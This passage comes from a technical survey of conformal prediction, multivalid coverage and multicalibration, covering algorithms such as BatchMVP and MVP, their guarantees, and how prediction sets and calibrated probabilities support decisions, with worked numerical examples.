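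The method also accepts partial membership. A hospital may want equal coverage for patients with different first languages but not have recorded those languages. If it knows the probability of each language given a patient's other data and diagnosis, it can use these probabilities in place of the zeros and ones that indicate group membership. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a hospital that has to estimate them can't be sure they are.

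### Coverage at each threshold

All these methods control average coverage in each group, but a useless procedure can do that too. One such procedure returns, for each question, all the options with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% in every group, including groups nobody listed. However, its sets contain no information about the question, and the stated 90% is wrong for every set a user sees, because a full set always contains the correct answer and an empty set never does.

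*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that coverage should also hold at each threshold. The useless procedure has only two thresholds, one with 100% coverage and one with 0%. BatchGCP can fail less severely. In the table of four kinds of question, its coverage is 95% at the threshold 0.323 and 85% at the other two.

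Multivalid coverage rules out both. It requires

P(correct answer ∈ C(X) | g(X) = 1, f(X) = t) = 1 − α

for every listed group g and every threshold t that the rule uses in that group. Jung and colleagues define an approximate version by squaring the coverage error at each threshold and averaging over the group:

P(g(X) = 1) · Σₜ P(f(X) = t | g(X) = 1) · (coverage in g at t − (1−α))² ≤ ε.

This has the same form as the definition of multicalibration, with coverage in place of accuracy and thresholds in place of confidence levels. Among Spanish questions in the table, the error is five points at both thresholds, so the value is 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125.

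As in multicalibration, the definition allows larger errors for smaller groups. It implies that the coverage error for a single pair of group and threshold is at most √(ε/p), where p is the share of all cases that belong to the pair. With ε = 0.0005, coverage can be off by up to 10 percentage points for a pair with 5% of the cases, and by up to about 22 points for a pair with 1%.

### BatchMVP, step by step

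To reach multivalid coverage, Jung and colleagues use an iterative algorithm called BatchMVP ("batch multivalid predictor"). It starts from any threshold rule.

1. Round all thresholds to a grid of evenly spaced values.
2. For every pair of group and threshold, multiply the share of cases in the pair by its squared coverage error.
3. Add up these values within each group. If no group's total exceeds ε, stop.
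4. Otherwise, take the pair with the largest value and shift the threshold of its members to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to 1−α. Then return to step 2.

Suppose BatchMVP starts from the table's thresholds, with ε = 0.0005 and a grid spacing of 0.001. The worst group-threshold pair is "all cases" at 0.323. It contains half of the questions and covers them 95% of the time, so the algorithm lowers their threshold to 0.306. It then raises the 0.170 threshold to 0.180 and the 0.476 threshold to 0.504, in either order. After these three shifts, all four kinds of question have 90% coverage.

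The Spanish medical questions benefit here because they happen to have their own threshold. If all four kinds of question had shared one threshold, with the same coverage rates as in the table, every pair would have averaged 90%. BatchMVP would have stopped immediately and left coverage for Spanish medical questions at 85%. Multivalid coverage therefore still gives no guarantee for an intersection of groups unless that intersection is itself listed as a group.

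A shift can undo earlier corrections, because the shifted cases may land on a threshold that other cases already use and change the coverage there. It is therefore not obvious that the algorithm ever stops.

### Why BatchMVP stops

Every shift provably lowers the expected pinball loss by at least a fixed amount. Since scores and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so the number of shifts is limited.

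To get a minimum amount, the proof needs a smoothness assumption. For every question, the probability that the correct answer's score falls in an interval of width w must be at most ρw, for some constant ρ. Now take a pair with share p and coverage error e. The slope of pinball loss equals the coverage error, so as the threshold moves towards its correct value, the slope shrinks from e to zero. By the smoothness assumption, this takes a move of at least e/ρ. The loss saved is the area under the slope, which is at least a triangle of height e and width e/ρ. The saving over all cases is therefore at least

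p · e² / (2ρ).

If the algorithm has not stopped, some group's total exceeds ε. That total is a sum over the m+1 values of a grid with spacing 1/m, so p · e² is at least ε/(m+1) for the worst pair. Rounding the new threshold to the grid cancels at most ρ/m² of the improvement from the update. With m = 8ρ²/ε, the improvement is larger than the amount cancelled, and the algorithm runs for at most on the order of ρ³/ε² rounds.

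This worst-case bound is very pessimistic. In the example, the narrowest range of scores gives ρ = 5, so ρ³/ε² is 500 million, but three shifts were enough. In Jung and colleagues' experiments, BatchMVP stopped after an average of 11 to 46 rounds.

If the scores are not smooth enough, adding noise guarantees some finite ρ, but less noise means a larger ρ and a weaker bound.

### How much data BatchMVP needs

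With a finite calibration set, BatchMVP may correct errors that are only sampling noise. In each round it picks a group, a threshold and a shift from a finite set of options, so the number of rules it could produce grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Jung and colleagues bound the sampling error for all these rules at once. The bound depends on the number of groups only through its logarithm, so a long list of groups requires little extra data. The bound is also tighter when the algorithm stops early, because fewer rules are possible.

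The worst-case sample size, however, grows as ρ⁹/ε⁶ times that logarithm, with a leading constant of 92,928. For scores between 0 and 1, ρ is at least 1, and even at ρ = 1, with ε = 0.001 and 20 groups, the theorem requires more than 10²⁵ calibration cases. So the theorem proves that the method works with enough data, but gives no practical assurance for any particular system. Anyone who deploys BatchMVP would have to measure coverage for each group and threshold on fresh labelled data.

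### Predictions in sequence

All the guarantees so far assume that new cases resemble the calibration data. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is predicting the severity of an infectious disease early in a pandemic, when patients and treatments are changing quickly. Predictions begin before there is much data, and the correct answer becomes known after each one.

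In this setting, the guarantee concerns the fraction of past cases that the sets covered, within each group and at each threshold, because there is no fixed distribution to define a coverage probability. The guarantee must hold even if an adversary who knows the algorithm chooses the cases.

Gupta and colleagues' proof that this is possible has three steps. First, they define a single loss that is small only if coverage is close to the target in every group and at every threshold. They then show that a forecaster who knew the adversary's distribution for the next round could keep this loss from growing much. Finally, they use the minimax theorem from game theory to show that a forecaster without this knowledge can do equally well on average by choosing predictions at random with the right probabilities. For prediction intervals with two free endpoints, finding those probabilities requires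 solving a very large optimisation problem in every round, which Bastani and colleagues consider impractical.

The algorithm MVP ("multivalid predictor") simplifies the problem by using one threshold instead of two interval endpoints. It divides the possible thresholds into m bins and keeps a running total for each pair of group and bin. The total rises by α for each covered case and falls by 1−α for each miss, so a positive total means too much coverage. When a new case arrives, MVP combines the totals for the case's groups into one number per bin, Cᵢ, which gives the most weight to large imbalances.

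If every Cᵢ is positive, MVP uses the threshold 0, and if every Cᵢ is negative, it uses 1. Otherwise, there are two neighbouring bins, i and i+1, where Cᵢ and Cᵢ₊₁ have opposite signs or at least one is zero. MVP then picks a threshold just below their common boundary, in bin i, with probability |Cᵢ₊₁| / (|Cᵢ| + |Cᵢ₊₁|), and otherwise uses the boundary itself.

This works because the two thresholds are almost identical. Unless the correct answer's score falls in the tiny gap between them, both thresholds cover the answer or both miss it. The choice of threshold then affects only which bin's count changes, and the probabilities make the expected effects on the two bins cancel. An adversary could defeat this by placing scores in the gap, so Bastani and colleagues assume that no round puts too much probability on so small an interval. Random noise in the scores is enough to ensure this.

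MVP's guarantee bounds the coverage error for each pair of a group and a threshold bin. For a pair that occurs n times, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. The earlier bound by Gupta and colleagues shrinks like √T/n, where T is the total number of rounds. For a pair with 10,000 cases out of a million, the MVP expression is 1% and the earlier one is 10%. Both leave out factors that depend on the numbers of groups and bins. For MVP, this factor is more than 140 with 20 groups and 40 bins, so the guarantee is informative only for pairs with very many cases. Bastani and colleagues believe that the factor comes from their proof and that the algorithm does better than the guarantee.

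MVP needs no separate calibration data, because the underlying model can train on all past cases. But it needs the correct answer after every prediction. A forecaster of stock-market volatility gets this automatically, whereas a company whose language model answers medical questions usually doesn't learn which answers were right.

### Regret and multivalid coverage

A much simpler sequential method suffices for group-conditional coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, use BatchGCP's formula, which has one adjustment per group, and update the adjustments after each case. A miss raises the adjustment for every group the case belongs to by η(1−α), where η is a step size, and a covered case lowers each of them by ηα. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, one miss adds 0.09 and nine covered cases together subtract 0.09.

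The size of an adjustment that starts at zero therefore equals η times the number of cases in the group times the group's coverage error. Coverage approaches the target as long as each adjustment grows more slowly than the number of cases in its group. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, with η = 1 and k groups, the adjustments grow at most on the order of √(kT). In their experiments the method reached its target faster than MVP, but it has no coverage guarantee at individual thresholds.

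Low pinball loss over a sequence does not guarantee coverage. The loss is usually judged by external regret, the difference between the total loss of the thresholds used and that of the best single threshold in hindsight. Suppose the target coverage is 50% and the correct answer's score alternates between 0.5 and 1. A forecaster who alternates between thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.05 per round, while the best fixed threshold has a loss of 0.125. The forecaster therefore has no regret, yet every prediction set misses the correct answer. The same can happen with independent draws from a fixed distribution if the threshold may depend on the question.

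Swap regret is a stricter standard. It compares the forecaster's loss with the loss after replacing each threshold with the best alternative for the rounds in which it was used. In the example, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1 would reduce the loss to zero, so the forecaster's swap regret is 0.05 per round.

Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret within every group implies approximate multivalid coverage, and vice versa. The proof assumes scores are neither too concentrated nor too sparse at any point. Low swap regret within a group means that, for each threshold t, no other threshold would have had a much lower pinball loss on the group's rounds where t was used. By the zero-derivative argument, t must then have coverage close to 1−α on those rounds. Existing algorithms that keep swap regret low within overlapping groups can therefore also produce multivalid prediction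 sets.

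## Theory: what multicalibration and multivalid coverage each imply

Jung and colleagues also call multivalid coverage "quantile multicalibration" because it has the same structure as multicalibration but uses a quantile instead of a mean. In multicalibration, a confidence score predicts the mean of Y, which is the accuracy if Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The threshold in multivalid coverage predicts a quantile of the correct answer's nonconformity score, such as the value that the score stays below in 90% of cases.

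| | Multicalibration | Multivalid coverage |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A probability for one answer | A set of answers at one fixed level |
| What has to match | Accuracy and stated confidence | Coverage and the target 1−α |
| Where it has to match | In each group, at each confidence level | In each group, at each threshold |
| Statistic | Mean | Quantile |
| Loss | Squared error | Pinball loss |
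| Weaker version | Multiaccuracy | Group-conditional coverage |

Multiaccuracy requires only that average confidence equal accuracy in each group. Suppose every answer in a group has a 50% chance of being right, and the score is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest. The average confidence is 50%, which satisfies multiaccuracy, but every score is off by 50 percentage points. This is the counterpart of the procedure that reaches 90% coverage by showing all the options nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise.

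### The iterative correction for multicalibration

The standard algorithm for multicalibration starts from any score, such as the model's own confidence, and follows the same steps as BatchMVP, but corrects calibration errors instead of coverage errors. Each round finds the worst pair of group and confidence level and replaces its confidence with its actual accuracy, rounded to a grid, whereas BatchMVP shifts a threshold. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this greedy version. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues goes through the pairs in turn and corrects every large error it finds.

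Suppose a model answers three equally common kinds of question, always with confidence 0.80. Its accuracy is 90% on English medical questions, 60% on Spanish medical questions and 80% on other Spanish questions. The listed groups are "medicine" and "Spanish", and ε is 0.001.

| Pair corrected | English, medical | Spanish, medical | Spanish, other | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1800 |
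| Spanish at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.1733 |
| Medicine at 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.1700 |
| Medicine at 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.1667 |
| Spanish at 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.1633 |

After the algorithm lowered the Spanish medical questions to 0.60, the Spanish questions remaining at 0.70 were underconfident, so it had to correct the Spanish group again. The algorithm must still stop eventually, because every correction lowers the squared error. If a pair contains a share p of the questions and its confidence differs from its accuracy by e, replacing the confidence with the accuracy lowers the mean squared error by exactly p · e², apart from rounding. The first correction affects two thirds of the questions and removes an error of 0.1, so it lowers the mean squared error by 0.0067.

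As with BatchMVP, the worst pair contributes at least ε/m on a grid of m values while the algorithm runs. With m = 1/ε, rounding cancels at most a quarter of the gain from correcting that pair, so the algorithm stops after at most about 1.3/ε² corrections. BatchMVP's bound has the same form, multiplied by ρ³ and a constant, where ρ measures how concentrated the nonconformity scores can be.

### Assumptions and strength of the guarantees

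The factor ρ appears only for quantiles, because multicalibration needs no smoothness assumption. Raising a confidence by 0.1 removes an underconfidence of 0.1 regardless of the data, but raising a threshold by 0.1 may change coverage by 30 points or not at all, depending on how many scores lie between the old and new thresholds.

Both algorithms face the problem that the data influence which pairs they examine. After each correction the confidence levels contain different cases, so the usual error bounds for a fixed list of averages do not apply. Jung and colleagues bound the error for every rule that BatchMVP could produce. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to the answers drawn from a dataset so that no single case affects them much. The noise also stops the algorithm from fitting quirks of the sample. Their sample size grows as

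log(number of groups) / (ε^5.5 · γ^1.5),

where γ is the share of the smallest group. With ε = γ = 0.1, this is ten million times the logarithm, before constants. Here ε limits the calibration error itself and not its average square, so the figure is not directly comparable with the one for BatchMVP, but both are far beyond most calibration sets.

Prediction sets have an advantage when data are scarce. Mondrian prediction and conditional calibration guarantee at least the target coverage in each group at any sample size, averaged over calibration draws. Multicalibration has no equivalent guarantee, because a confidence score can be miscalibrated by being too high or too low. A designer who is unsure of a prediction set's threshold can raise it and lose only precision, but lowering a confidence score to be cautious can make it too low.

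Gupta and colleagues, whose sequential methods cover means, variances and intervals, call this one-sided guarantee an advantage of conformal prediction over their own work. Their coverage can be above or below the target, with an error that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. They describe a workaround, which they call inelegant, that aims for half the permitted miss rate and outputs the full range of outcomes until the error bound is below the other half.

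### From a confidence score to a prediction set

Suppose a multicalibrated score gives the top answer a probability of 0.7. If the remaining 0.3 all belongs to one other option, those two options cover every case. If it is spread evenly over three other options, a set must include three of the four options to reach 90%. The score is the same in both situations, so it cannot determine the smallest 90% set.

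Multicalibrated confidence in the top answer determines a crude prediction set, which contains only that answer when its confidence is at least 0.9 and all the options otherwise. Within every listed group, the single answers are right at least 90% of the time and the full sets always contain the correct answer, so each group has at least 90% coverage. But a user would see all four options at a confidence of 0.89, even if two of them were almost certainly wrong.

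If every answer has a probability, a prediction set can be built by adding answers from most to least probable until their probabilities sum to at least 0.9. With probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set has three answers and a total of 0.95. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, a 2021 paper on forecasts with three outcome classes, notes that sets built from class probabilities have valid coverage if the probabilities are true, but that coverage is not guaranteed if they are estimates.

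Valid coverage does not require the true probabilities. Calibrating each answer's probability separately is not quite enough, because whether answer B enters the set also depends on the probabilities of the others. Let Y now be the correct answer and pₐ(X) the probability assigned to answer a. It suffices that

E[g(X) · 1{a ∈ C(X)} · (1{Y = a} − pₐ(X))] = 0, for every group g and answer a.

Each answer's probability must be right on average over the group's questions whose sets include that answer. Summing this condition over all answers shows that the group's coverage equals the average total probability inside its sets, which is at least 0.9 because every set is built to contain at least that much. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) takes this general approach, using a sequential algorithm that calibrates the whole vector of probabilities and builds valid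 sets from it.

### From a prediction set to a confidence score

A 90% set {A, B} is compatible with probabilities of 0.85 for A and 0.05 for B, or 0.45 for each. Multivalid coverage doesn't imply that this particular set has a 90% chance of containing the correct answer, because the guarantee is an average over all questions in the group with the same threshold. Half of those questions might have one-option sets with 84% coverage and the other half three-option sets with 96% coverage. The average is 90%, but a user who takes a one-option set to be 90% certain is overconfident. Adding "questions where the model gives one option more than 0.8" as a group would reduce this problem, since membership is known before calibration.

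Sets at many levels contain more information than a set at one level. For a numerical outcome, quantiles at 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% describe most of the distribution, and their average approximates the mean. For a list of options, suppose the set is {A} at the 85% level and {A, B} at the 90% level. If coverage meets its target among all questions with this pair of sets, A is right at least 85% of the time on those questions. However, multivalid coverage at each level separately does not guarantee that condition, because questions that share a threshold at one level may have different thresholds at another.

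### Yes/no outcomes

With only two possible answers, a probability of 0.7 for "yes" means 0.3 for "no", so a calibrated probability determines the prediction set. At a 90% target, the set contains only "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.9, only "no" when it is below 0.1, and both in between. The probability can't be recovered from the set, though, because a set with both answers is compatible with any probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

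*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) studies this case and adds a third object, a confidence interval for the probability of "yes" among cases with the same score. It calls a score f (ε, α)-calibrated if, with probability at least 1−α, f is within ε of the probability of "yes" among those cases. Its theorems connect the three objects as follows.

**Calibrated scores and valid confidence intervals can be converted into each other.** If f is (ε, α)-calibrated, then f ± ε is a valid interval, so a score of 0.7 with ε = 0.05 gives the interval from 0.65 to 0.75. Conversely, the midpoints of valid intervals form a calibrated score, with ε equal to half the width of the widest interval.

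**Some confidence intervals must also be prediction sets.** If a method's intervals for the probability of "yes" at each score are valid for every distribution, then whenever scores never repeat exactly, they must also contain the outcome itself, coded as 0 or 1, with probability at least 1−α. This is because we cannot tell from finite data whether each case has a 70% chance of "yes" or each case has a fixed answer and 70% of the answers are "yes". If the answers are fixed, the probability at each score is 0 or 1, the same as the outcome, so a valid interval for the probability has to contain the outcome.

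This can keep the intervals wide however much data there is. If every outcome is a fair coin flip, a 90% interval must contain both 0.5 and the actual outcome (0 or 1) in at least 80% of cases. In those cases it is at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least 0.4.

**One-to-one recalibration has no such guarantee.** Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two common methods, pass a model's scores through a smooth increasing curve. If the scores never repeat before recalibration, they never repeat after it, so neither method can guarantee calibration for every distribution, even with unlimited data. Both may still work well on particular data.

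Grouping scores into a finite number of bins avoids the impossibility, because the cases in a bin share one score and their average outcome is easy to estimate. For B bins, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that with probability at least 1−α, every bin's estimated probability is within

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N

of the true one, where N is the number of calibration cases in the bin and V is the variance of their outcomes. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and an accuracy of 70%, the error is at most 6.6 percentage points for a bin with 1,000 cases and 33 points for a bin with 100. The multicalibration algorithm also works on a grid, so it falls on the possible side of this divide.

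Split conformal prediction needs no bins because it gives valid sets for any score, but its sets may be uninformative where calibration is easy. In the coin-flip example, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, while any 90% prediction set must contain both answers at least 80% of the time.

### Intervals from calibrated means and variances

For a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure after treatment, a calibrated mean doesn't tell us how much outcomes vary around it. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore calibrates the variance too, and derives prediction intervals from both estimates.

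Variances do not average the way means do. Suppose half the patients always have outcome 0, the other half always have outcome 1, and a perfect model tells them apart. It correctly predicts a variance of 0 for everyone, but the variance over all patients is 1/4. A rule that compared predicted variance with pooled variance would reject the perfect model. Jung, Lee and colleagues solve this by comparing only patients with the same predicted mean, for whom variances average correctly. Their condition requires that, among a group's members with predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ², the true mean be μ and the true variance be σ².

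The algorithm estimates variances from squared distances to the predicted means, but it also has to check those means within each level of predicted variance, so each depends on the other. It alternates between correcting the means and the variances, and a squared-error argument like the one above shows that it stops.

The intervals come from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution:

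P(|Y − μ| ≥ t) ≤ σ²/t².

Setting the right-hand side to α gives the interval μ ± σ/√α. Apart from approximation errors, this interval has coverage of at least 1−α among members of a listed group with the same predicted mean and variance, so calibrated moments imply group-wise coverage.

These intervals are wide because Chebyshev's inequality must hold even for the worst possible distribution. At α = 0.1, the interval extends 3.16 standard deviations in each direction. If outcomes are normally distributed, 1.64 would be enough, and the wider interval covers about 99.8% of cases. Jung, Lee and colleagues also allow higher moments, which can narrow the interval somewhat. For normal outcomes, using the fourth moment reduces the half-width to 2.34 standard deviations. Two years later, Jung and colleagues cited this over-coverage as a drawback of the moment method when they introduced BatchGCP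 and BatchMVP, which estimate the required quantile directly.

### What additional groups buy

A longer list of groups strengthens both guarantees, but it may not improve the predictions. Fedorova and colleagues study when adding groups lowers the squared error under multicalibration. For example, a company that needs calibrated confidence for each topic could also add groups such as "answers whose written reasoning expresses uncertainty", even though nobody needs calibration on those groups for its own sake.

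Their example has three equally common cases, with a tolerance of 0.2:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| After correction with groups {1, 3} and {2} | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After adding group {1} | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Cases 1 and 3 have the same score and belong to the same group, so the large underconfidence in one partly cancels the overconfidence in the other, and the group's error falls within the tolerance. Adding a group that contains only case 1 reveals the error, and the mean squared error falls from 0.227 to 0.013. A stricter tolerance with the original groups would have reduced the squared error only to 0.167, because no group separates the two cases and both would have moved to 0.5.

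Fedorova and colleagues call added groups "internally important" if they offer a more valuable correction than the original groups at some step of the greedy algorithm, or if the final score is still miscalibrated on them. They prove that added groups can lower the squared error only if they are internally important, because otherwise the algorithm makes the same corrections as it would without them. They assume that the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the original groups.

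A group's internal importance does not guarantee that adding it improves the scores. In another of their examples, the true probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.6, and the initial scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With {1, 2} as the only group, the algorithm ends at 1, 0 and 0.2. When a group containing all three cases is added, the most valuable correction moves cases 1 and 3 together to 0.8. All three cases then have a score of 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the remaining errors are within the tolerance. The mean squared distance from the true probabilities is 0.24, compared with 0.053 without the added group. Even with a stricter tolerance, the algorithm could not separate cases 1 and 2, because they now share a score and belong to the same groups.

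The final score is still better than the initial squared distance of 0.48. This fits a general result by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues that, for any predictor, there is an ε-multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most 6ε higher. Multicalibration therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all, compared with the starting point, although a longer list can do worse than a shorter one.

Adding a group to BatchGCP can make prediction sets larger on average, even though the lowest pinball loss it can reach never rises, because the group gives it one more adjustment. Suppose half the cases have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. In the other half, 80% of scores are below 0.2 and the rest are spread evenly up to 1. A single threshold of 0.2 gives 90% coverage overall, with 100% in the first half and 80% in the second. Listing both halves as groups changes the threshold to 0.18 for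 the first half and 0.60 for the second, which raises the average from 0.20 to 0.39. If the score is the distance from a predicted number, the average interval is almost twice as wide.

Sets can also shrink. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in one half and between 0 and 1 in the other, separate thresholds would lower the average threshold from 0.80 to 0.675. Under the most cautious threshold, however, adding a group can enlarge a set but never shrink it. An informative group tends to make a confidence score more accurate, but its effect on set size depends on which cases the old threshold failed to cover.

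### How far the two methods are alternatives

Multicalibration and multivalid prediction sets are alternatives when choosing what to show the user. Someone with labelled cases and a list of groups can use them to correct a probability or to set a threshold, and a small dataset may not be enough for both. Calling the guarantees alternatives is misleading, because with more than two options, a multicalibrated top-answer score implies only crude sets, and multivalid sets at one level do not yield a probability for any answer.

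A designer can also use the methods in sequence, by multicalibrating the probabilities of all the options on one part of the labelled data, then fitting thresholds on the rest with one minus the new probability as the nonconformity score. Using the same cases for both steps would break exchangeability. With separate data, coverage holds even if multicalibration works poorly, and better probabilities usually mean smaller sets.

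## Theory: when a decision needs a probability and when it needs a set

Suppose a language model answers a question with A, and the user objects that the answer is B. The model can hold (keep A), yield (switch to B) or check, for example by looking up a source. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of A and B is right, and that wrongly holding has a loss of 4 and wrongly yielding a loss of 1.

### Probabilities and expected cost

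If A is right with probability p, holding has an expected loss of 4(1−p) and yielding has an expected loss of p, so holding is better when p is above 0.8. At p = 0.7, the model is more likely to be right than the user, but it should still yield because the expected loss is 1.2 for holding and 0.7 for yielding.

Suppose checking incurs a loss of 0.5 and always reveals the right answer. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to yield when p is below 0.5, check when p is between 0.5 and 0.875, and hold when p is higher. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the classic version of this policy, Chow's rule, which puts a fixed penalty on declining to answer. If checking incurred a loss above 0.8, it would never be worthwhile, because the better of holding and yielding never has an expected loss above 0.8.

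The policy works if the confidence score p is calibrated among disputed answers, which calibration among all answers does not ensure. A fraction p of the disputed answers with score p are then right, so the average loss from holding on them is 4(1−p), and no other way of choosing actions from the score has a lower average loss. People with different losses can use the same score and change only the cutoffs.

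*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) stresses that calibrated scores can still differ in how informative they are. This difference affects the average loss. If 70% of disputed answers are right and every score is 0.7, a model without the option to check would always yield, with an average loss of 0.7. If the score instead separated the same answers into halves with accuracies of 95% and 45%, the model could hold on the first half and yield on the second, with an average loss of 0.325.

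When there are many possible answers, a decision may depend on the whole list of probabilities, and the data needed to calibrate that list fully grow exponentially with its length. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker condition, decision calibration, is enough for a cautious decision maker. For each action, the probabilities only have to be right on average over the cases in which they lead to that action. A choice among holding, yielding and checking would therefore require three such conditions.

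The average result of an action depends only on how often each answer is correct among the cases where someone takes that action. Following decision-calibrated probabilities therefore has the same average result in every possible world that satisfies the conditions. In one of those worlds, every probability is exactly true, and no policy does better than following them. So no policy can guarantee a better average result in all these worlds, although another might do better in the actual one.

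### Prediction sets and a floor on utility

With only a prediction set, the model could keep its answer if the user's answer lies outside the set and reopen the question if it lies inside. The model is wrong to keep its answer only when the user's answer is correct and the set has missed it. At 90% coverage, this happens in at most 10% of all cases. Coverage does not limit how often the model reopens a question needlessly.

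Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify the kind of decision maker for whom sets are the right tool. This person wants a high floor under the result, and accepts that the result may fall below it with probability α. Write u(a, y) for the utility of action a when y is correct, which in the example is minus the cost. A policy a(X) with floor ν(X) must satisfy

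P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and the aim is to make the average floor as high as possible.

The worst-case rule picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss over the answers in the prediction set. If the set is {A}, the model holds, and if it is {B}, the model yields. If the set contains both answers, the worst-case losses are 4 for holding, 1 for yielding and 0.5 for checking, so the model checks.

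Kiyani and colleagues prove that for α below 0.5, if the decision maker knows only the sets and their marginal coverage, no other rule guarantees a higher average floor across all distributions consistent with that coverage. They also prove that a set designed for the decision can replace all the information about a question without lowering the floor.

To see why, we can start with the best policy and floor possible with full knowledge of the data. For each question, the set contains every answer for which the policy's action reaches the floor. By the condition above, these sets have coverage of at least 1−α, and applying the worst-case rule to them gives a floor at least as high. Conversely, if the sets have valid coverage, the worst result inside each set is a valid floor, because the result can fall below it only when the set misses the correct answer.

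This goal differs from minimising expected loss. Suppose checking is impossible and A is right with probability 0.85. A 90% set must then contain both answers, so the worst-case rule is to yield, which has an expected loss of 0.85. Holding has a lower expected loss of 0.6, but it would lead to a loss of 4 in 15% of cases, more than the 10% the decision maker accepts.

The guarantee is also marginal, like the coverage it depends on. Suppose half of the disputed answers are right with probability 0.98 and the other half with probability 0.82. Holding on all of them is wrong 10% of the time, so a maximum loss of zero is a valid guarantee at the 90% level. But on the harder half, the model wrongly holds 18% of the time, for an average loss of 0.72, when checking would have meant a loss of 0.5. If the harder half is listed as a group, the model must check at least some of those questions. Kiyani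 and colleagues note that their results extend to overlapping groups chosen in advance.

Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, estimates the best sets from a model's probabilities, then adjusts a single parameter on calibration data. The floor is valid even if the probabilities are poor, but it may then be low.

### Costs outside the set

A floor that may fail 10% of the time says nothing about how bad those failures are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead minimise the expected loss in the worst case consistent with the coverage. If ℓ_in(a) is the largest loss from action a over answers inside the set, and ℓ_out(a) the largest over answers outside it, the worst-case expected loss is

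ℓ_in(a) + α · max(ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a), 0).

The worst possible distribution puts probability 1−α on the worst answer inside the set. It puts the remaining α on the worst answer outside the set if that answer is even worse.

For the set {A} with α = 0.1, the worst-case expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for holding, 0.5 for checking and 1 for yielding, so the model should hold. If the loss from wrongly holding were 40 instead of 4, the worst-case expected loss for holding would be 4, and the model should check. The worst-case rule of Kiyani and colleagues chooses holding in both cases because it ignores answers outside the set.

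Wang and Dobriban derive their rule for sets that have 90% coverage at every input, which no method can guarantee in general. Their algorithm guarantees only marginal coverage, so the evidence that the rule helps in practice comes from experiments. In one test, a model sorted chest X-rays into four diagnoses and then chose among no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more testing. Under the original loss values, the new algorithm had a slightly higher average loss than Risk-Averse Calibration but made fewer of the worst mistakes. When Wang and Dobriban multiplied the loss for severe mistakes by ten, the losses of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply at higher values of α. The new algorithm's losses stayed stable, and it made almost none of the worst mistakes. Acting on recalibrated probabilities had the lowest average loss under the original values but led to far more of the worst mistakes,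 as expected from a method that targets average loss.

All these results assume that the action doesn't change the outcome. This is true of a disputed answer, which is right or wrong whatever the model does, but not of a medical treatment. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, therefore use a separate prediction set for each action. They require 90% coverage for the outcome of the treatment that the worst-case rule selects, because 90% coverage for each treatment's set isn't enough. Suppose there are two treatments, and each one's set is too optimistic for a different 10% of patients. The rule tends to choose the treatment with the over-optimistic set, so up to 20% of patients could have an outcome outside the set that determined their treatment. Zheng and Jin prove that the worst-case rule is optimal under their requirement, in the same sense as before.

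### Sets do not rank their members

The theorems about floors do not help someone who wants to minimize average loss. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible, so such a person has no single best way to use it.

They describe several ways people might fill the gap. Suppose three diagnoses have prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a 95% set contains only the last two. Someone who takes the set to show what is possible would divide the 95% in proportion to the priors and get about 63% and 32%. Someone else might give each diagnosis in the set 50%. Neither answer follows from the coverage guarantee, and the two can lead to different decisions.

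In the disputed question, the set {A, B} is compatible with both p = 0.5, where yielding has the lower expected loss, and p = 0.85, where holding does. Someone who knew how often A was right when this set appeared could choose correctly, but they would be using a probability as well as the set.

Hullman and colleagues accept that a worst-case rule may suit some medical decisions. A doctor with little time might also use a set to decide which conditions to investigate. These are good reasons to show a set, but it can't replace a probability when the decision depends on average loss.

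### Errors among single-answer sets

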